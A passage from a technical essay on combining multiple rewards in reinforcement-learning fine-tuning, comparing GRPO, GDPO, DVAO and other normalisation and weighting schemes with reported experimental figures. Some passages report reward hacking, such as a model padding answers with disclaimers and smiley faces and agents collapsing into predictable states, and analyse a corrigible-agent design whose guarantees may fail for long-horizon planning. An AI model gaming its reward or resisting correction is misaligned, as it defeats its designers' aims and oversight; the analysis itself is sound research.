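*Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (2026) reports this kind of noise late in the training of translation models, and adds 0.0001 to the standard deviation as a safeguard. This helps only when the responses are almost exactly tied. When the standard deviation is 0.01, it changes the advantage by about 1 per cent.

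*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) also argues for the division, interpreting it as an adaptive step size that lets the model take larger steps on prompts where the rewards vary little. This is a reason to adjust the step for each prompt, but it doesn't imply that each reward in a sum should have its own adjustment. In a raw sum, small differences in formatting stay small as long as correctness varies. If we standardise the rewards separately, noise in one can be scaled up to the same spread as real differences in another.

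### When the main reward stops varying

Ordinary GRPO also magnifies a minor reward if the main one gives every response the same score. Suppose all the responses in a group fail their task and earn the same amount C. A secondary reward s with a small coefficient λ then makes the only difference between them, so R = C + λ·s and

A = λ·(s − mean of s)/(λ·σs) = (s − mean of s)/σs

The coefficient cancels. Making λ ten times smaller changes nothing, unless something else also varies within the group.

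Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested this with language models acting in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. The models earned 10 points for completing a task and a small reward for improving their predictions of what they would observe next. They learned to stay in predictable situations, where their predictions became perfect. Success ended at 1 per cent or less whether λ was 0.01, 0.03 or 0.1. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, success was 51.6 per cent, about the same as the 49.5 per cent for training without the prediction reward.

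Standardising the two rewards separately prevented the collapse but didn't restore normal performance. The success rate was 31.2 per cent in one run, and in a final test on 140 games both such runs did worse than matching runs without the prediction reward. This is good evidence that separate standardisation doesn't necessarily make a minor reward harmless.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, report a similar collapse in mathematical reasoning. They gave a bonus for short correct answers and a length-based penalty for wrong ones. With a weight of only 0.01 on the penalty, accuracy fell from 88.8 to 65.8 per cent over 1,200 steps. But accuracy also fell to 59.6 per cent in one of their two runs without any penalty, so the penalty can't be the whole explanation. Their published formula also penalises short wrong answers more than long ones, which is the opposite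 of what their explanation assumes. They argue that the advantage can grow without limit as the answers become more similar in length, but in their groups of 16 it can't exceed 3.87. That is still large for a trivial difference in length.

A magnified minor reward can also be useful. Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, trained a small model on 30 competition problems without giving it the answers. A response earned 1 if it agreed with the majority of its group and −1 otherwise, with at most 0.05 added or subtracted for certain patterns in the model's uncertainty as it wrote. When all the responses agreed, this adjustment was the only difference between their rewards, and its coefficient approximately cancelled. Including the adjustment raised the average score on four benchmarks by 2.08 percentage points over training on agreement alone. The result doesn't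 show how much of the gain came from the unanimous groups, but it does show that minor rewards at full strength don't always ruin training.

### Differences in spread that should count

A designer may have chosen the spread of a reward deliberately. If success earns 10 points and good formatting earns 0.1, the designer has probably decided that formatting should matter only slightly. Standardising each reward removes the effect of this decision, and a weight then only has an effect if it is applied afterwards. For this reason, *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) divides all components of a robot's advantage by a single number, which preserves their relative sizes.

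Differences in spread between groups can matter too. *Marginally Correct Tool Caches Can Reverse Group-Normalized Policy Updates* (2026) gives an example with a single reward. Action A always earns 0.9. Action B earns 1 with a probability of 0.8 and otherwise earns 0, so its average is only 0.8. If a group contains one of each, B is usually ahead by 0.1 and occasionally behind by 0.9, for an average difference of

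0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.9 = −0.10

But standardising two unequal scores always gives 1 and −1, however far apart they were. B's average advantage is then 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6, so training favours B, the worse action. When the model tries both actions equally often, this happens in groups of up to 16 responses but not in groups of 32 or 64. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation favours A at every group size.

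Standardising removes the difference between a frequent small gain and a rare large loss, so a disaster like the collapse of the warehouse stack could count for even less than it did in the raw sum.

A rare, large difference can also cause trouble if rewards aren't divided by the standard deviation, because it then produces a very large update. But dividing can cause trouble when the differences are small. *AMDKernelVault* (2026) trained a model to write fast programs for graphics chips, with separate rewards for compiling, correctness and speed. Early on, most attempts earned almost the same total, and dividing magnified the small differences until training collapsed. Subtracting the mean without dividing fixed this.

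### Tests of separate standardisation on other tasks

*GDPO* (2026) presents a successor to MO-GRPO that standardises each reward within its group, adds the results, and then standardises the sum across the batch of prompts. *Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing* (2026) uses this method to balance a reward for making the requested change against a reward for leaving the rest of the image alone. Adding the two rewards before standardising lowered the score on a measure of editing quality by about 1.5 points.

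The results for writing code are less favourable. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, trained models of four sizes with seven rewards, including a weight of 0.60 for passing all the tests and 0.05 for correct formatting. They compared GRPO, GDPO and their own method by the average percentage of problems solved on four benchmarks:

| Model size (billions of parameters) | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
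|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25.96 | 25.95 | 28.05 |
| 1.5 | 35.59 | 35.40 | 36.39 |
| 3 | 43.29 | 43.41 | 45.56 |
| 7 | 47.28 | 48.88 | 51.49 |

GDPO was clearly better than GRPO only for the largest model, while CorrGRPO did best at every size. CorrGRPO keeps the designer's weighted sum instead of standardising each reward separately. It changes only the number that GRPO divides by, using the correlations between the rewards instead of the standard deviation of their total. For any one prompt, its advantages are therefore GRPO's advantages multiplied by a positive constant, so the same reward dominates under both methods. The gains must come from changes in how much each prompt contributes and how large the updates are, so the balance between rewards was apparently not the main obstacle in this task.

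Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, describes four unsuccessful attempts to standardise five rewards separately for an agent that answers questions by searching. The rewards covered the accuracy of the answer, its support in the sources, the cost of searching, redundant searches and unnecessary actions. None of the four runs did better than an earlier one that combined the rewards before standardising. Verma thinks that several of the rewards rise and fall together, so the separate signals partly cancelled and diluted the signal for accuracy. The dilution makes sense, because five uncorrelated rewards with equal weights each account for only a fifth of the variance in the advantage. But one run crashed or became unstable and another ran out of memory, so the results are weak evidence about the method.

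## Once rewards are normalised, do weights control priorities?

Standardising each reward removes the influence of its spread, so the weights should then be able to express importance. *GDPO*, a paper from NVIDIA, tested this by training the same model with several different weights. The results suggest that the model's priorities depend both on the weights and on how easy each reward is to earn, which standardising doesn't change.

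### Where the weights go

The argument for GDPO begins with a group of two responses and two pass-or-fail rewards with equal weights. Suppose the first response fails both checks. The totals are then 0 and 1 if the second response passes one check, and 0 and 2 if it passes both. GRPO standardises these totals. Any two unequal totals become −0.71 and 0.71 when standardised with the sample standard deviation, so GRPO reinforces the second response equally strongly in both cases. GDPO standardises each reward before adding, so the second response gets 0.71 for passing one check and 1.41 for passing both.

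In larger groups, GDPO can also separate responses that have the same total. Suppose that, of four responses, A passes only the first check, B and C pass only the second, and D fails both. Under GRPO, A, B and C get the same advantage. Under GDPO, A gets 0.63 while B and C get 0.37 each, because A's pass is rarer. *GDPO* presents such distinctions as information that GRPO loses, but a designer who gave the checks equal weights may have meant that one pass is as good as another. One of the paper's examples is also mistaken. If three responses each pass exactly one of two checks, each response's two standardised rewards are opposites, so with equal weights they cancel and GDPO can't separate the responses either.

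GDPO applies the weights after standardising:

A = w1·Z1 + ... + wn·Zn

Here Zi is reward i after standardisation within the group. Standardisation cancels any weights applied to the raw rewards. *RVPO* (2026) points this out for its own weights on pass-or-fail criteria for medical answers, such as 1.0 for essential criteria and 0.3 for optional ones. Applying the weights after standardisation lowered the scores of the paper's method, though only in single exploratory runs.

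The final standardisation, across the batch of prompts, keeps the advantages from growing as designers add rewards. Without it, some training runs failed to converge. It doesn't change the rewards' relative weights, because it divides every advantage in the batch by the same number.

In a group of 16 responses, the gap between passing and failing a check after normalisation is between 2 and 4.1 standard deviations, depending on how many responses pass. Correctness therefore needs more than about 2.1 times the weight of formatting to guarantee that a correct answer with a formatting mistake outranks a correctly formatted wrong answer. In a raw sum of pass-or-fail rewards, any weight above that of formatting would be enough.

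A response can rank above others and still have a negative advantage. In the earlier example, one of 16 responses has a formatting mistake. If that response is correct, its advantage is w − 3.87, where w is the weight on correctness, so training discourages it unless w is above 3.87. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) calls this kind of reversal "advantage priority inversion".

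### Four weights for short answers

The weight test in *GDPO* used a DeepSeek-R1 model with 7 billion parameters and 40,000 competition problems in mathematics. A response earned 1 for a correct answer and 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models write. The weight on correctness was always 1, and the weight on length was 1, 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. These are the results on AIME, a difficult American school competition:

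| Length weight | GRPO: correct | GRPO: too long | GDPO: correct | GDPO: too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2% | 2.1% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| 0.75 | 51.2% | 2.5% | 54.4% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 52.1% | 2.3% | 53.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.25 | 53.3% | 4.9% | 54.7% | 3.9% |

Halving the weight on length from 1 to 0.5 raised the share of overlong answers by only 0.2 percentage points under GRPO and 0.6 under GDPO. The share fell when the weight went from 0.75 to 0.5. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect, which was still small given that 85.6 per cent of the model's answers were too long before training. The averages over five mathematics tests follow the same pattern. Under GDPO, the share of overlong answers was 0.2 per cent at a weight of 1, 0.5 per cent at weights of 0.75 and 0.5, and 1.6 per cent at 0.25.

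*GDPO* concludes that weights don't reliably set priorities when one objective is much easier than another. Another possibility is that the objectives conflicted little. If a model can keep nearly all its answers short while losing little accuracy, it should do so at all four weights, just as the warehouse robot follows Medium at every exchange rate from 34 to 99. Accuracy under GRPO did rise each time the length weight fell, but the total rise was 3.1 points, which is only about one problem in a 30-problem competition.

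In a driving experiment, weights had more effect when the rewards were standardised separately. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, trained a model on a weighted sum of three safety rules and a score for progress and comfort. They compared equal weights with a set that put 0.8 of the total weight on staying within the drivable area. With separately standardised rewards, the heavier weight raised compliance with that rule from 66.1 to 76.5 per cent. With a raw sum, it raised compliance only from 62.5 to 64.3 per cent. But the model had complied 78.9 per cent of the time before this training, so compliance fell even with the heavier weight.

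### Models learn the easy reward first

*GDPO* attributes this to a model's tendency to maximise the easier reward first, whatever its weight. The model can meet a length limit by stopping sooner, but it needs many updates to get better at hard problems. In runs with a smaller model, the length reward reached its maximum within about the first 100 of 500 steps under both GRPO and GDPO, while correctness fell. Correctness later recovered, more fully under GDPO. In *JudgePanel* (2026), which trained a model to judge answers through simulated discussions, the reward for correct formatting levelled off after about 50 steps while the other rewards kept improving.

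Lowering the weight on the easy reward mostly delays its takeover. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) found that the weights affected when a secondary reward took over, but not where training ended up. In its simplified model of GRPO, no single positive weight on the secondary reward prevents a takeover on every prompt. Once every response in a group is short enough, the weight on length has no effect until a long response appears.

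*Make Sparse Rewards Count* (2026) offers the related explanation that models learn some rewards more slowly because those rewards are active less often. It weights each reward in inverse proportion to the square root of how often it is active, and recalculates the weights for every batch. A reward active a sixteenth as often as another gets four times the weight. How often a reward is active is hard to separate from how difficult it is, since a model rarely earns a difficult reward.

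### Rewarding short answers only when they are correct

The remedy in *GDPO* is to give the length reward only to correct answers. With a weight of w on length, the raw totals change as follows:

| Length reward | Correct and short | Correct but long | Wrong but short | Wrong and long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For any short answer | 1 + w | 1 | w | 0 |
| Only for correct short answers | 1 + w | 1 | 0 | 0 |

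Under the first rule with equal weights, a short wrong answer scores as much as a long correct one. Under the second it scores nothing. The same model then produced these results on AIME:

| Length weight | GRPO: correct | GRPO: too long | GDPO: correct | GDPO: too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.3% | 29.2% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 55.5% | 38.3% | 56.0% | 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 56.5% | 43.8% | 57.7% | 32.1% |
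| 0.25 | 56.8% | 51.2% | 57.7% | 32.8% |

With GDPO and equal weights, accuracy rose from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent, above the model's 55.4 per cent before training. Across the five tests, average accuracy rose from 68.8 to 70.4 per cent, and the average share of overlong answers rose from 0.2 to 4.9 per cent.

*GDPO* reports that weights behave more predictably once rewards are normalised, with each reduction in weight allowing more long answers. That pattern describes GRPO well. Under GDPO, however, nearly all of the change on AIME came between weights of 1 and 0.75, and the additional long answers did not improve accuracy there.

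However, the new rule also changes the objective. If C is 1 for a correct answer and L is 1 for a short one, the total was C + w·L and is now C + w·C·L. Being short now adds to the total only if the answer is also correct, which no weighted sum of C and L can express. So the experiment doesn't show that weights had begun to control the old trade-off.

The original sum gives the original model a higher score. On AIME with equal weights, the GDPO model trained for short answers of any kind scores 0.531 + 0.998 = 1.529, and the one trained with the conditional reward scores 0.577 + 0.877 = 1.454. The second model gains 4.6 points of accuracy and loses 12.1 points of compliance with the limit, so it scores higher on the original sum only if the weight on length is below 4.6/12.1 = 0.38. Many designers would still prefer the second model, which suggests that the original sum with equal weights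 was not what they wanted.

Under the conditional reward, a model that can't solve a problem gains nothing by giving up early, which is a drawback for a designer who pays for every token. The rule also doesn't put correctness above everything else. With w = 1, a model that gets 60 per cent of problems right in short answers scores 1.2, while one that gets 70 per cent right in long answers scores 0.7.

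A coding experiment combined the conditional length reward with an unconditional reward for programs that run without errors. Under GDPO, adding the unconditional reward cut the share of faulty programs on the CodeContests benchmark from 13.2 to 2.5 per cent and barely changed the share of tests passed. On the TACO benchmark, it cut the share of faulty programs from 36.2 to 28.0 per cent, but the share of tests passed also fell, from 48.4 to 45.1 per cent.

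### Weights that follow the spread

Other methods keep the rewards as they are and change the weights during training. Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, recalculate the weights for every group, giving each standardised reward a weight of

wi·σi / Σ wj·σj

where σi is the reward's standard deviation within the group. They argue that a reward with a wider spread carries a stronger learning signal. In the earlier translation example, equal starting weights become 0.8 for readability and 0.2 for accuracy.

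But standardising divides each reward by σi, and this rule multiplies it by σi again. The two cancel, which leaves

A = Σ wi·(Ri − mean of Ri) / Σ wj·σj

DVAO has the same numerator as GRPO, but it divides by the weighted sum of the individual rewards' spreads, where GRPO divides by the spread of the total reward. In the translation example, DVAO's advantages are all 0.6 times GRPO's, so training still pushes hardest towards the least accurate translation. DVAO adjusts the weights on the standardised rewards so that the weights on the raw rewards stay fixed. It therefore preserves the designer's exchange rate between rewards within each group, even if mismatched scales produced that rate by accident.

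DVAO does change the size of the updates. When rewards conflict, their spreads add up to much more than the spread of their sum, so the update is smaller. This may explain why DVAO did better than a raw sum with the same weights. In a mathematics test with a limit of 4,000 tokens, a 4-billion-parameter model reached 42.2 per cent accuracy with DVAO and 39.0 per cent with the raw sum. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 47.5 and 46.3 per cent. DVAO also kept more answers within the limit. When Jiang and colleagues varied the weight on accuracy from 0.1 to 0.9, compliance with the limit stayed high, so the easy objective, compliance, was again not very sensitive to its weight.

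In the same experiments, GDPO reached only 13.4 and 14.7 per cent accuracy, worse than the untrained models. Summing the standardised rewards without the final batch step gave 38.8 and 45.4 per cent. Since *GDPO* found that the batch step made training more stable, something in this set-up probably went wrong, and the comparison is a poor guide to the two methods.

### Weights that fall as a reward is mastered

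*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* lowers a reward's weight as its average approaches the maximum. If s is the average reward in the batch, as a fraction of the possible range, the weight on the standardised reward becomes

wi·(1 − s)^γ

The designer chooses γ, which controls how quickly the weight falls. Setting it to 0 gives GDPO. Suppose correctness averages 0.4, formatting averages 0.95, and both start with a weight of 1. With γ = 1 the weights become 0.6 and 0.05, so correctness counts 12 times as much as formatting. A response that is 1.5 standard deviations above average on formatting and 0.5 below on correctness has an advantage of 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 under GDPO. With γ = 1 the advantage becomes 0.075 − 0.3 = −0.225, so training now discourages the response. The sign changes at γ = 0.44.

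Standardising makes gains count for more when a pass rate is already high, and the rule counteracts this. If all prompts have the same pass rate, setting γ to 0.75 makes a small gain at 99 per cent count about a quarter as much as one at 50 per cent, instead of five times as much. This reflects a familiar preference that improvement matters less once a requirement is nearly met.

*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* compared several methods on a 7-billion-parameter model with rewards for correctness and shortness. One was *SAW* (2026), which bases its weights on each reward's standard deviation divided by its mean. (That ratio doesn't depend on the unit of the reward, but it does depend on where zero is. Scoring a check from 1 to 2 instead of 0 to 1 would lower it.) The last column adds the two average rewards:

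| Method | Correctness | Length reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.327 | 0.419 | 0.746 |
| GDPO | 0.448 | 0.997 | 1.445 |
| DVAO | 0.452 | 0.996 | 1.448 |
| SAW | 0.510 | 0.927 | 1.437 |
| New rule, γ = 0.25 | 0.476 | 0.986 | 1.462 |
| New rule, γ = 0.75 | 0.533 | 0.923 | 1.456 |
| New rule, γ = 1 | 0.540 | 0.899 | 1.439 |

The sums for the trained models are almost the same. The methods differ mostly in how much brevity they give up for correctness, and γ controls that trade-off. A designer who wants more correct answers can raise γ, but γ now does part of what the weights were meant to do.

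On four other mathematics benchmarks, the rule with γ = 0.75 averaged 49.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 47.4 for SAW, 42.6 for GDPO and 40.0 for DVAO. DVAO was less accurate than GDPO, the reverse of what Jiang and colleagues found. The new rule's answers averaged 856 tokens, compared with 487 for GDPO. In a separate set of 15 comparisons with GDPO, the new rule was more accurate in 12 but had more overlong answers in 10, though never more than 1.7 per cent.

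Weights that respond to the rewards can also respond to errors in them. The same paper set the length reward to zero for an arbitrary 30 per cent of responses. This makes the model appear to have mastered the length reward less well, and can widen the reward's spread. Compared with clean training, correctness fell by 10.2 points with DVAO, which erased almost all of the model's gain, and by 5.9 with GDPO. It fell by 2.1 to 2.7 points with the new rule and by 2.3 with SAW. Each figure comes from a single run. Jiang and colleagues themselves warn that DVAO may give too much weight to a noisy reward.

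### Can a moving weight still express a priority?

A weight that changes can still express a priority if its rule holds fixed something the designer chose. DVAO holds fixed the exchange rate between raw rewards. The mastery-based rule holds fixed the starting weights and γ, but it also relies on the stated maximum of each reward. If a faulty check rejects a tenth of good responses, that reward can never count as more than 90 per cent mastered, so it keeps some of its weight however good the model becomes.

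Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, treat the two situations separately. When a designer has supplied weights, their first method keeps them fixed and multiplies the whole weighted reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2, which is larger when the latest version of the model extends the Pareto front. This factor can't change any exchange rate. Under standard GRPO it has no effect, because every response in a group gets the same factor and dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels it. The differences they report for GRPO, such as a rise in accuracy from 83.2 to 85.0 per cent with one set of weights, are therefore probably due to chance.

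The second method assumes that nobody has stated preferences. It starts with equal weights for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. A reward's weight then grows when learning it would change the model a lot and also help with the other rewards. The weight on conciseness soon fell to about 0.2, and most of what it lost went to accuracy. Yet under GRPO the resulting answers averaged 650 tokens, compared with 842 for fixed weights chosen to favour conciseness and clarity, with almost the same accuracy. The method is useful if the designer wants good results on everything, but the final weights reflect how the model learns rather than what anyone values.

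A higher total reward does not always come with better performance on the main objective. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) adjusts for correlations between rewards. With four rewards, its method achieved more reward during training than GDPO, but its accuracy score on new problems was about 0.49, compared with 0.52 for both GDPO and GRPO.

A designer can also state the priority as a target and let the weight change until the model meets it, as with the agent that had to divide its time between rooms. *What to Edit Next* (2026) trained a model to suggest follow-up edits to images, adjusting the weights on length and diversity in this way and keeping the other three fixed.

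Girgis and colleagues applied the same principle to school mathematics, setting targets for correctness and formatting and rewarding short answers. Their largest model got 88.7 per cent of problems right using 257 tokens on average, compared with 76.8 per cent using 127 tokens for GDPO. With this approach, the designer expresses priorities through the targets. A weight that ends up near zero may belong to an essential requirement that the model found easy to meet.

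## What can replace fixed weights or be added to them?

A designer can also state priorities as an order, a limit or an exponent. Each alternative deals with scale in a different way, and each leaves the designer something to choose:

| Method | What deals with scale | What states the priority | What the designer still chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank the objectives, with thresholds | Ranking avoids adding them | The order | A threshold for each objective, in its own units |
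| Leave very large gaps between weights | A known bound on each objective | The order | The bounds and the size of the gaps |
| Curve each objective, then add | The curve, in part | The steepness of each curve | Units, and where zero lies |
| Multiply the objectives | Multiplication, which cancels units | Exponents | Where zero lies |
| Set a limit on an objective | An algorithm that finds the weight | The limit | A limit the system can meet |
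| Limit each objective's pull on training | An algorithm that responds to each objective's spread | The relative sizes of the limits | The limits |

### Putting the objectives in order

A lexicographic order compares options on the most important objective and uses the next one only to break ties, much as a dictionary orders words by their first letter. Exact ties are rare, as we saw with an absolute ban on breakages, but thresholds create more of them. In the version that Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, define, every objective except the last has a threshold τi, and the comparison uses

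min(ui, τi)

instead of ui. Two options that both reach the threshold therefore tie, and the next objective decides.

Suppose the warehouse manager puts breakages first, with a threshold of one an hour. Fast exceeds the threshold, Medium and Careful both meet it, and Medium wins because it moves more parcels than Careful. Counting parcels in pallets or truckloads doesn't change the result. But if someone counts breakages in boxes of ten and leaves the threshold at 1, Fast's four breakages become 0.4 of a box. All three policies then meet the threshold, and the robot follows Fast.

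A designer can avoid units by replacing a fixed threshold with a slack, a percentage by which a result may fall short of the best available. Tercan and Prabhu contrast "I need to get there in 30 minutes" with allowing a journey up to 20 per cent slower than the fastest possible. If the manager puts parcels first and accepts up to 25 per cent fewer than the best policy moves, the cut-off is 300 parcels and the robot follows Medium. But the cut-off depends on the best policy available. Adding Reckless, which moves 410 parcels, raises it to 307.5, so Medium falls below it and the robot follows Fast, although nobody wants Reckless. A percentage slack is also useless for breakages, because the lowest number is zero and 25 per cent more than zero is still zero.

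Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2021), in *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*, used orders of this kind for agents that have to do a task without disturbing their surroundings. They found that such agents can have trouble with noisy estimates. The robot might have this trouble if its estimate of Medium's breakages varied between 0.99 and 1.01, because its choice would then switch between 300 parcels and 200.

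Thresholded orders also make learning harder. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates the value of each action from the values of the situations it leads to. Tercan and Prabhu explain that the equation behind it doesn't hold for thresholded orders. For instance, whether a robot should hurry depends on whether it has already broken something this hour, which it may not be able to tell from its present surroundings. Tercan and Prabhu propose adjusting the policy directly instead, in a direction that improves the most important objective still below its threshold while protecting the more important ones.

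Skalse, Hammond and colleagues proved in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that their algorithms converge to a lexicographically best policy. But according to Tercan and Prabhu, those algorithms are for strict orders, in which an agent may not give up any of a higher objective to gain more of a lower one.

### Imitating an order with very large weights

A large enough weight can act as a ban when the options are known, so a weighted sum can also imitate a strict order. Suppose no policy moves more than 400 parcels an hour and breakages come in whole numbers. If k, the weight on breakages, is above 400, no number of parcels can make up for one extra breakage. If the robot instead compares average breakages, and the smallest difference that matters is 0.001, k has to be above 400,000.

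Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses such gaps to design an agent that is corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or shut it down. The agent has five objectives, from most to least important:

1. Wait for human approval before acting.
2. Keep the off-switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid irreversible effects.
5. Do the task.

The condition on truthfulness illustrates how the gaps work. The truthfulness objective is 1 if everything the agent says is true and −1 otherwise, so a lie costs 2·w3. The objective for irreversible effects lies between −1 and 0, and the task reward lies between −B and B. A lie can therefore gain at most w4 + 2B·w5 on these two objectives, and the agent never gains by lying if

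w3 > w4/2 + B·w5

A similar condition requires w4 to exceed (2B/c)·w5, where B is the bound on the task reward. For the argument to work, c must be the smallest penalty for an irreversible effect that the designer wants to prevent. If w5 = 1, B = 1 and c = 0.01, w4 must be above 200. If the task reward is in cents instead of euros, B is 100 and w4 must be above 20,000. Nayebi notes that a designer can clip or rescale the task reward to a fixed range such as −1 to 1. The fixed bound corrects for scale, and the weights express only an order.

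Very large weights also magnify errors. With w4 = 201, an error of 0.01 in the estimated effect of an action changes the total by about 2, as much as the full range of the task reward. The agent might then choose between two equally safe actions based on that error, regardless of how well each does the task.

Nayebi proves that an agent which maximises this sum in a single step is corrigible, and extends the result to many steps with imperfectly learned objectives. However, the extension has a very restrictive assumption. Let γ be the factor by which the agent discounts rewards one step later. Each safety margin must exceed

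2·(w1 + w2 + w3 + w4 + B·w5)·γ/(1 − γ)

One of the margins is c·w4 − 2B·w5, which is less than w4 because c is at most 1. The first three weights are larger than w4, so the expression above is more than 8·w4·γ/(1 − γ). The assumption can hold only if 1 > 8γ/(1 − γ), so γ must be below 1/9. An agent that plans ahead usually needs a γ of 0.9 or more. Nayebi suggests enlarging the gaps as γ approaches 1, but this can't satisfy the assumption, because w4 cancels out. The agent might still behave well at higher values of γ, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The underlying difficulty is that an agent can accept a loss on a safety objective now for a larger gain on the same objective later, and no gap between objectives prevents that.

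### Curving each objective before adding

A curve can give priority to whichever objective is doing badly, without making it absolute. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, propose a function called SFELLA (split-function exp-log loss aversion):

f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is above 0

f(x) = 1 − e^(−x) otherwise

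The agent applies f to each objective and adds the results. Gains above zero count for less and less, while losses below zero count for more and more. With raw counts, the robot's three policies score

Fast: ln(401) + (1 − e⁴) = −47.6

Medium: ln(301) + (1 − e) = 3.99

Careful: ln(201) + 0 = 5.30

so the robot follows Careful. No one entered a weight, but the curve has an exchange rate at every point. At 300 parcels and one breakage, it is 301·e, or about 818 parcels per breakage.

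Changing the unit of a large positive objective hardly matters, because ln(a·x) = ln a + ln x and ln a is the same for every option. Careful still wins if we count parcels in hundreds. But the unit of a negative objective matters a lot. If we count breakages in boxes of ten, Medium wins with 5.60, ahead of Fast with 5.50.

Smith and colleagues tested what happens when the scales change, using small grid worlds from earlier work by Vamplew and colleagues. In one, the agent delivers bottles and sometimes drops one, which breaks. In another, it has to get past a crate without pushing it into a corner. The agent has one objective for the task and another for its impact on the surroundings. The researchers multiplied one objective at a time by factors from 0.01 to 100, and compared SFELLA with an equally weighted sum and with a thresholded order that puts impact first. These are average scores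 over 5,000 rounds of learning, on a separate measure that penalises lasting damage:

| Change of scale | Bottles: sum | Bottles: SFELLA | Bottles: threshold | Crate: sum | Crate: SFELLA | Crate: threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.48 | 6.54 | 1.81 | −14.97 | −10.29 | 10.76 |
| Task × 0.01 | 6.01 | 5.51 | 1.96 | 10.82 | 10.86 | 10.77 |
| Task × 100 | 1.35 | 6.40 | 1.81 | −14.97 | −10.97 | 10.82 |
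| Impact × 0.01 | 1.47 | 1.38 | 1.46 | −14.98 | −14.97 | −14.97 |
| Impact × 100 | 6.05 | −3.49 | −0.48 | 10.86 | 3.76 | 10.49 |

The weighted sum depends only on the ratio of the two scales, so dividing the task reward by 100 has almost the same effect as multiplying the impact penalty by 100. The thresholded order is unaffected by the scale of the task reward. But when the impact penalty shrinks and the threshold stays the same, pushing the crate into a corner no longer counts as a violation, and the score falls from 10.76 to −14.97.

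Much as its formula suggests, SFELLA in the bottle world is fairly insensitive to the scale of the task reward and very sensitive to the scale of the impact penalty. In the crate world, however, shrinking the task reward makes a difference, probably because the logarithm is nearly straight close to zero and so no longer cancels a change of unit. Smith and colleagues included a scaling factor for each objective in their general formula but left it at 1 in the experiments. These results suggest that a designer would have to set it.

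SFELLA learned faster than the thresholded order in the bottle world, where the thresholded agent made slow and uneven progress on the task while it was learning to limit its impact. Smith and colleagues tested whether smoothness was the reason by rounding the objectives before applying the curve. Rounding the impact objective to whole numbers lowered SFELLA's score from 6.54 to 4.08, which supports the idea that smoothness helps. After training, the best of the new functions and the thresholded order performed about equally well.

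An agent's performance can also depend on whether it applies the curve to total expected rewards, as in these results, or to each reward as it arrives. The two versions don't give the same result in general, although Smith and colleagues expected them to. Applying the curve to the total of four breakages gives 1 − e⁴ = −53.6, while applying it to each breakage and adding the results gives 4·(1 − e) = −6.9. When Smith and colleagues applied the curve to each reward separately, SFELLA lost its lead in the bottle world.

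### A threshold for harmlessness

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, applied a similar curve to rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. Their transformation has a threshold τ, a penalty factor β for rewards below it, and a parameter γ that controls how quickly gains above it lose value. With γ = 1, it is

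β·(r − τ) if r is at most τ

ln(r − τ + 1) if r is above τ

Suppose one answer scores 4 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness, while another scores 1 for both. Both sum to 2. If we transform only harmlessness, with τ = 0 and β = 2, the first answer scores 4 − 4 = 0 and the second scores 1 + ln 2 ≈ 1.69.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with these settings and another with the plain sum, then used a larger model to compare their answers. Excluding ties, the transformed version won 75 per cent of the comparisons on harmlessness and 52 per cent on helpfulness. On harmlessness, 55 per cent of the comparisons were ties, so it won about 34 per cent of the total and lost 11 per cent. The model trained on the plain sum had also learned to exploit its rewards by adding disclaimers, smiley faces and "I hope this helps!"

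This is only modest evidence for the curve. The researchers chose its settings by a search on validation data, while the plain sum had fixed equal weights. Setting β to 2 also doubles the weight on harmlessness below the threshold, so a fairer test would include a plain sum with a higher weight on harmlessness.

The results of removing one part at a time are also puzzling. With β = 1, harmlessness never has more influence than in the plain sum, yet the model became much more evasive and won only 7 per cent of the non-tied comparisons on helpfulness. Something other than the balance between the two rewards must have affected that run. With the heavier penalty but no curve above the threshold, the model was slightly less harmless and more helpful than with the full version, so the penalty seems to account for most of the full version's effect.

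Unlike the breakage limit, the threshold depends on an arbitrary zero point. A reward model trained on comparisons between answers learns only differences in score, so adding 5 to every score would change none of its predictions. It also wouldn't change how a plain sum ranks the answers, but it would move many of them from below the threshold to above it. A threshold of 0 is therefore specific to one reward model, and the designer has to search for a new threshold after training another.

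### Multiplying instead of adding

The product that Menzies and colleagues studied for drugs uses the weights as exponents. It needs objectives with positive values, where higher is better:

U = u1^w1 · u2^w2 · ... · un^wn

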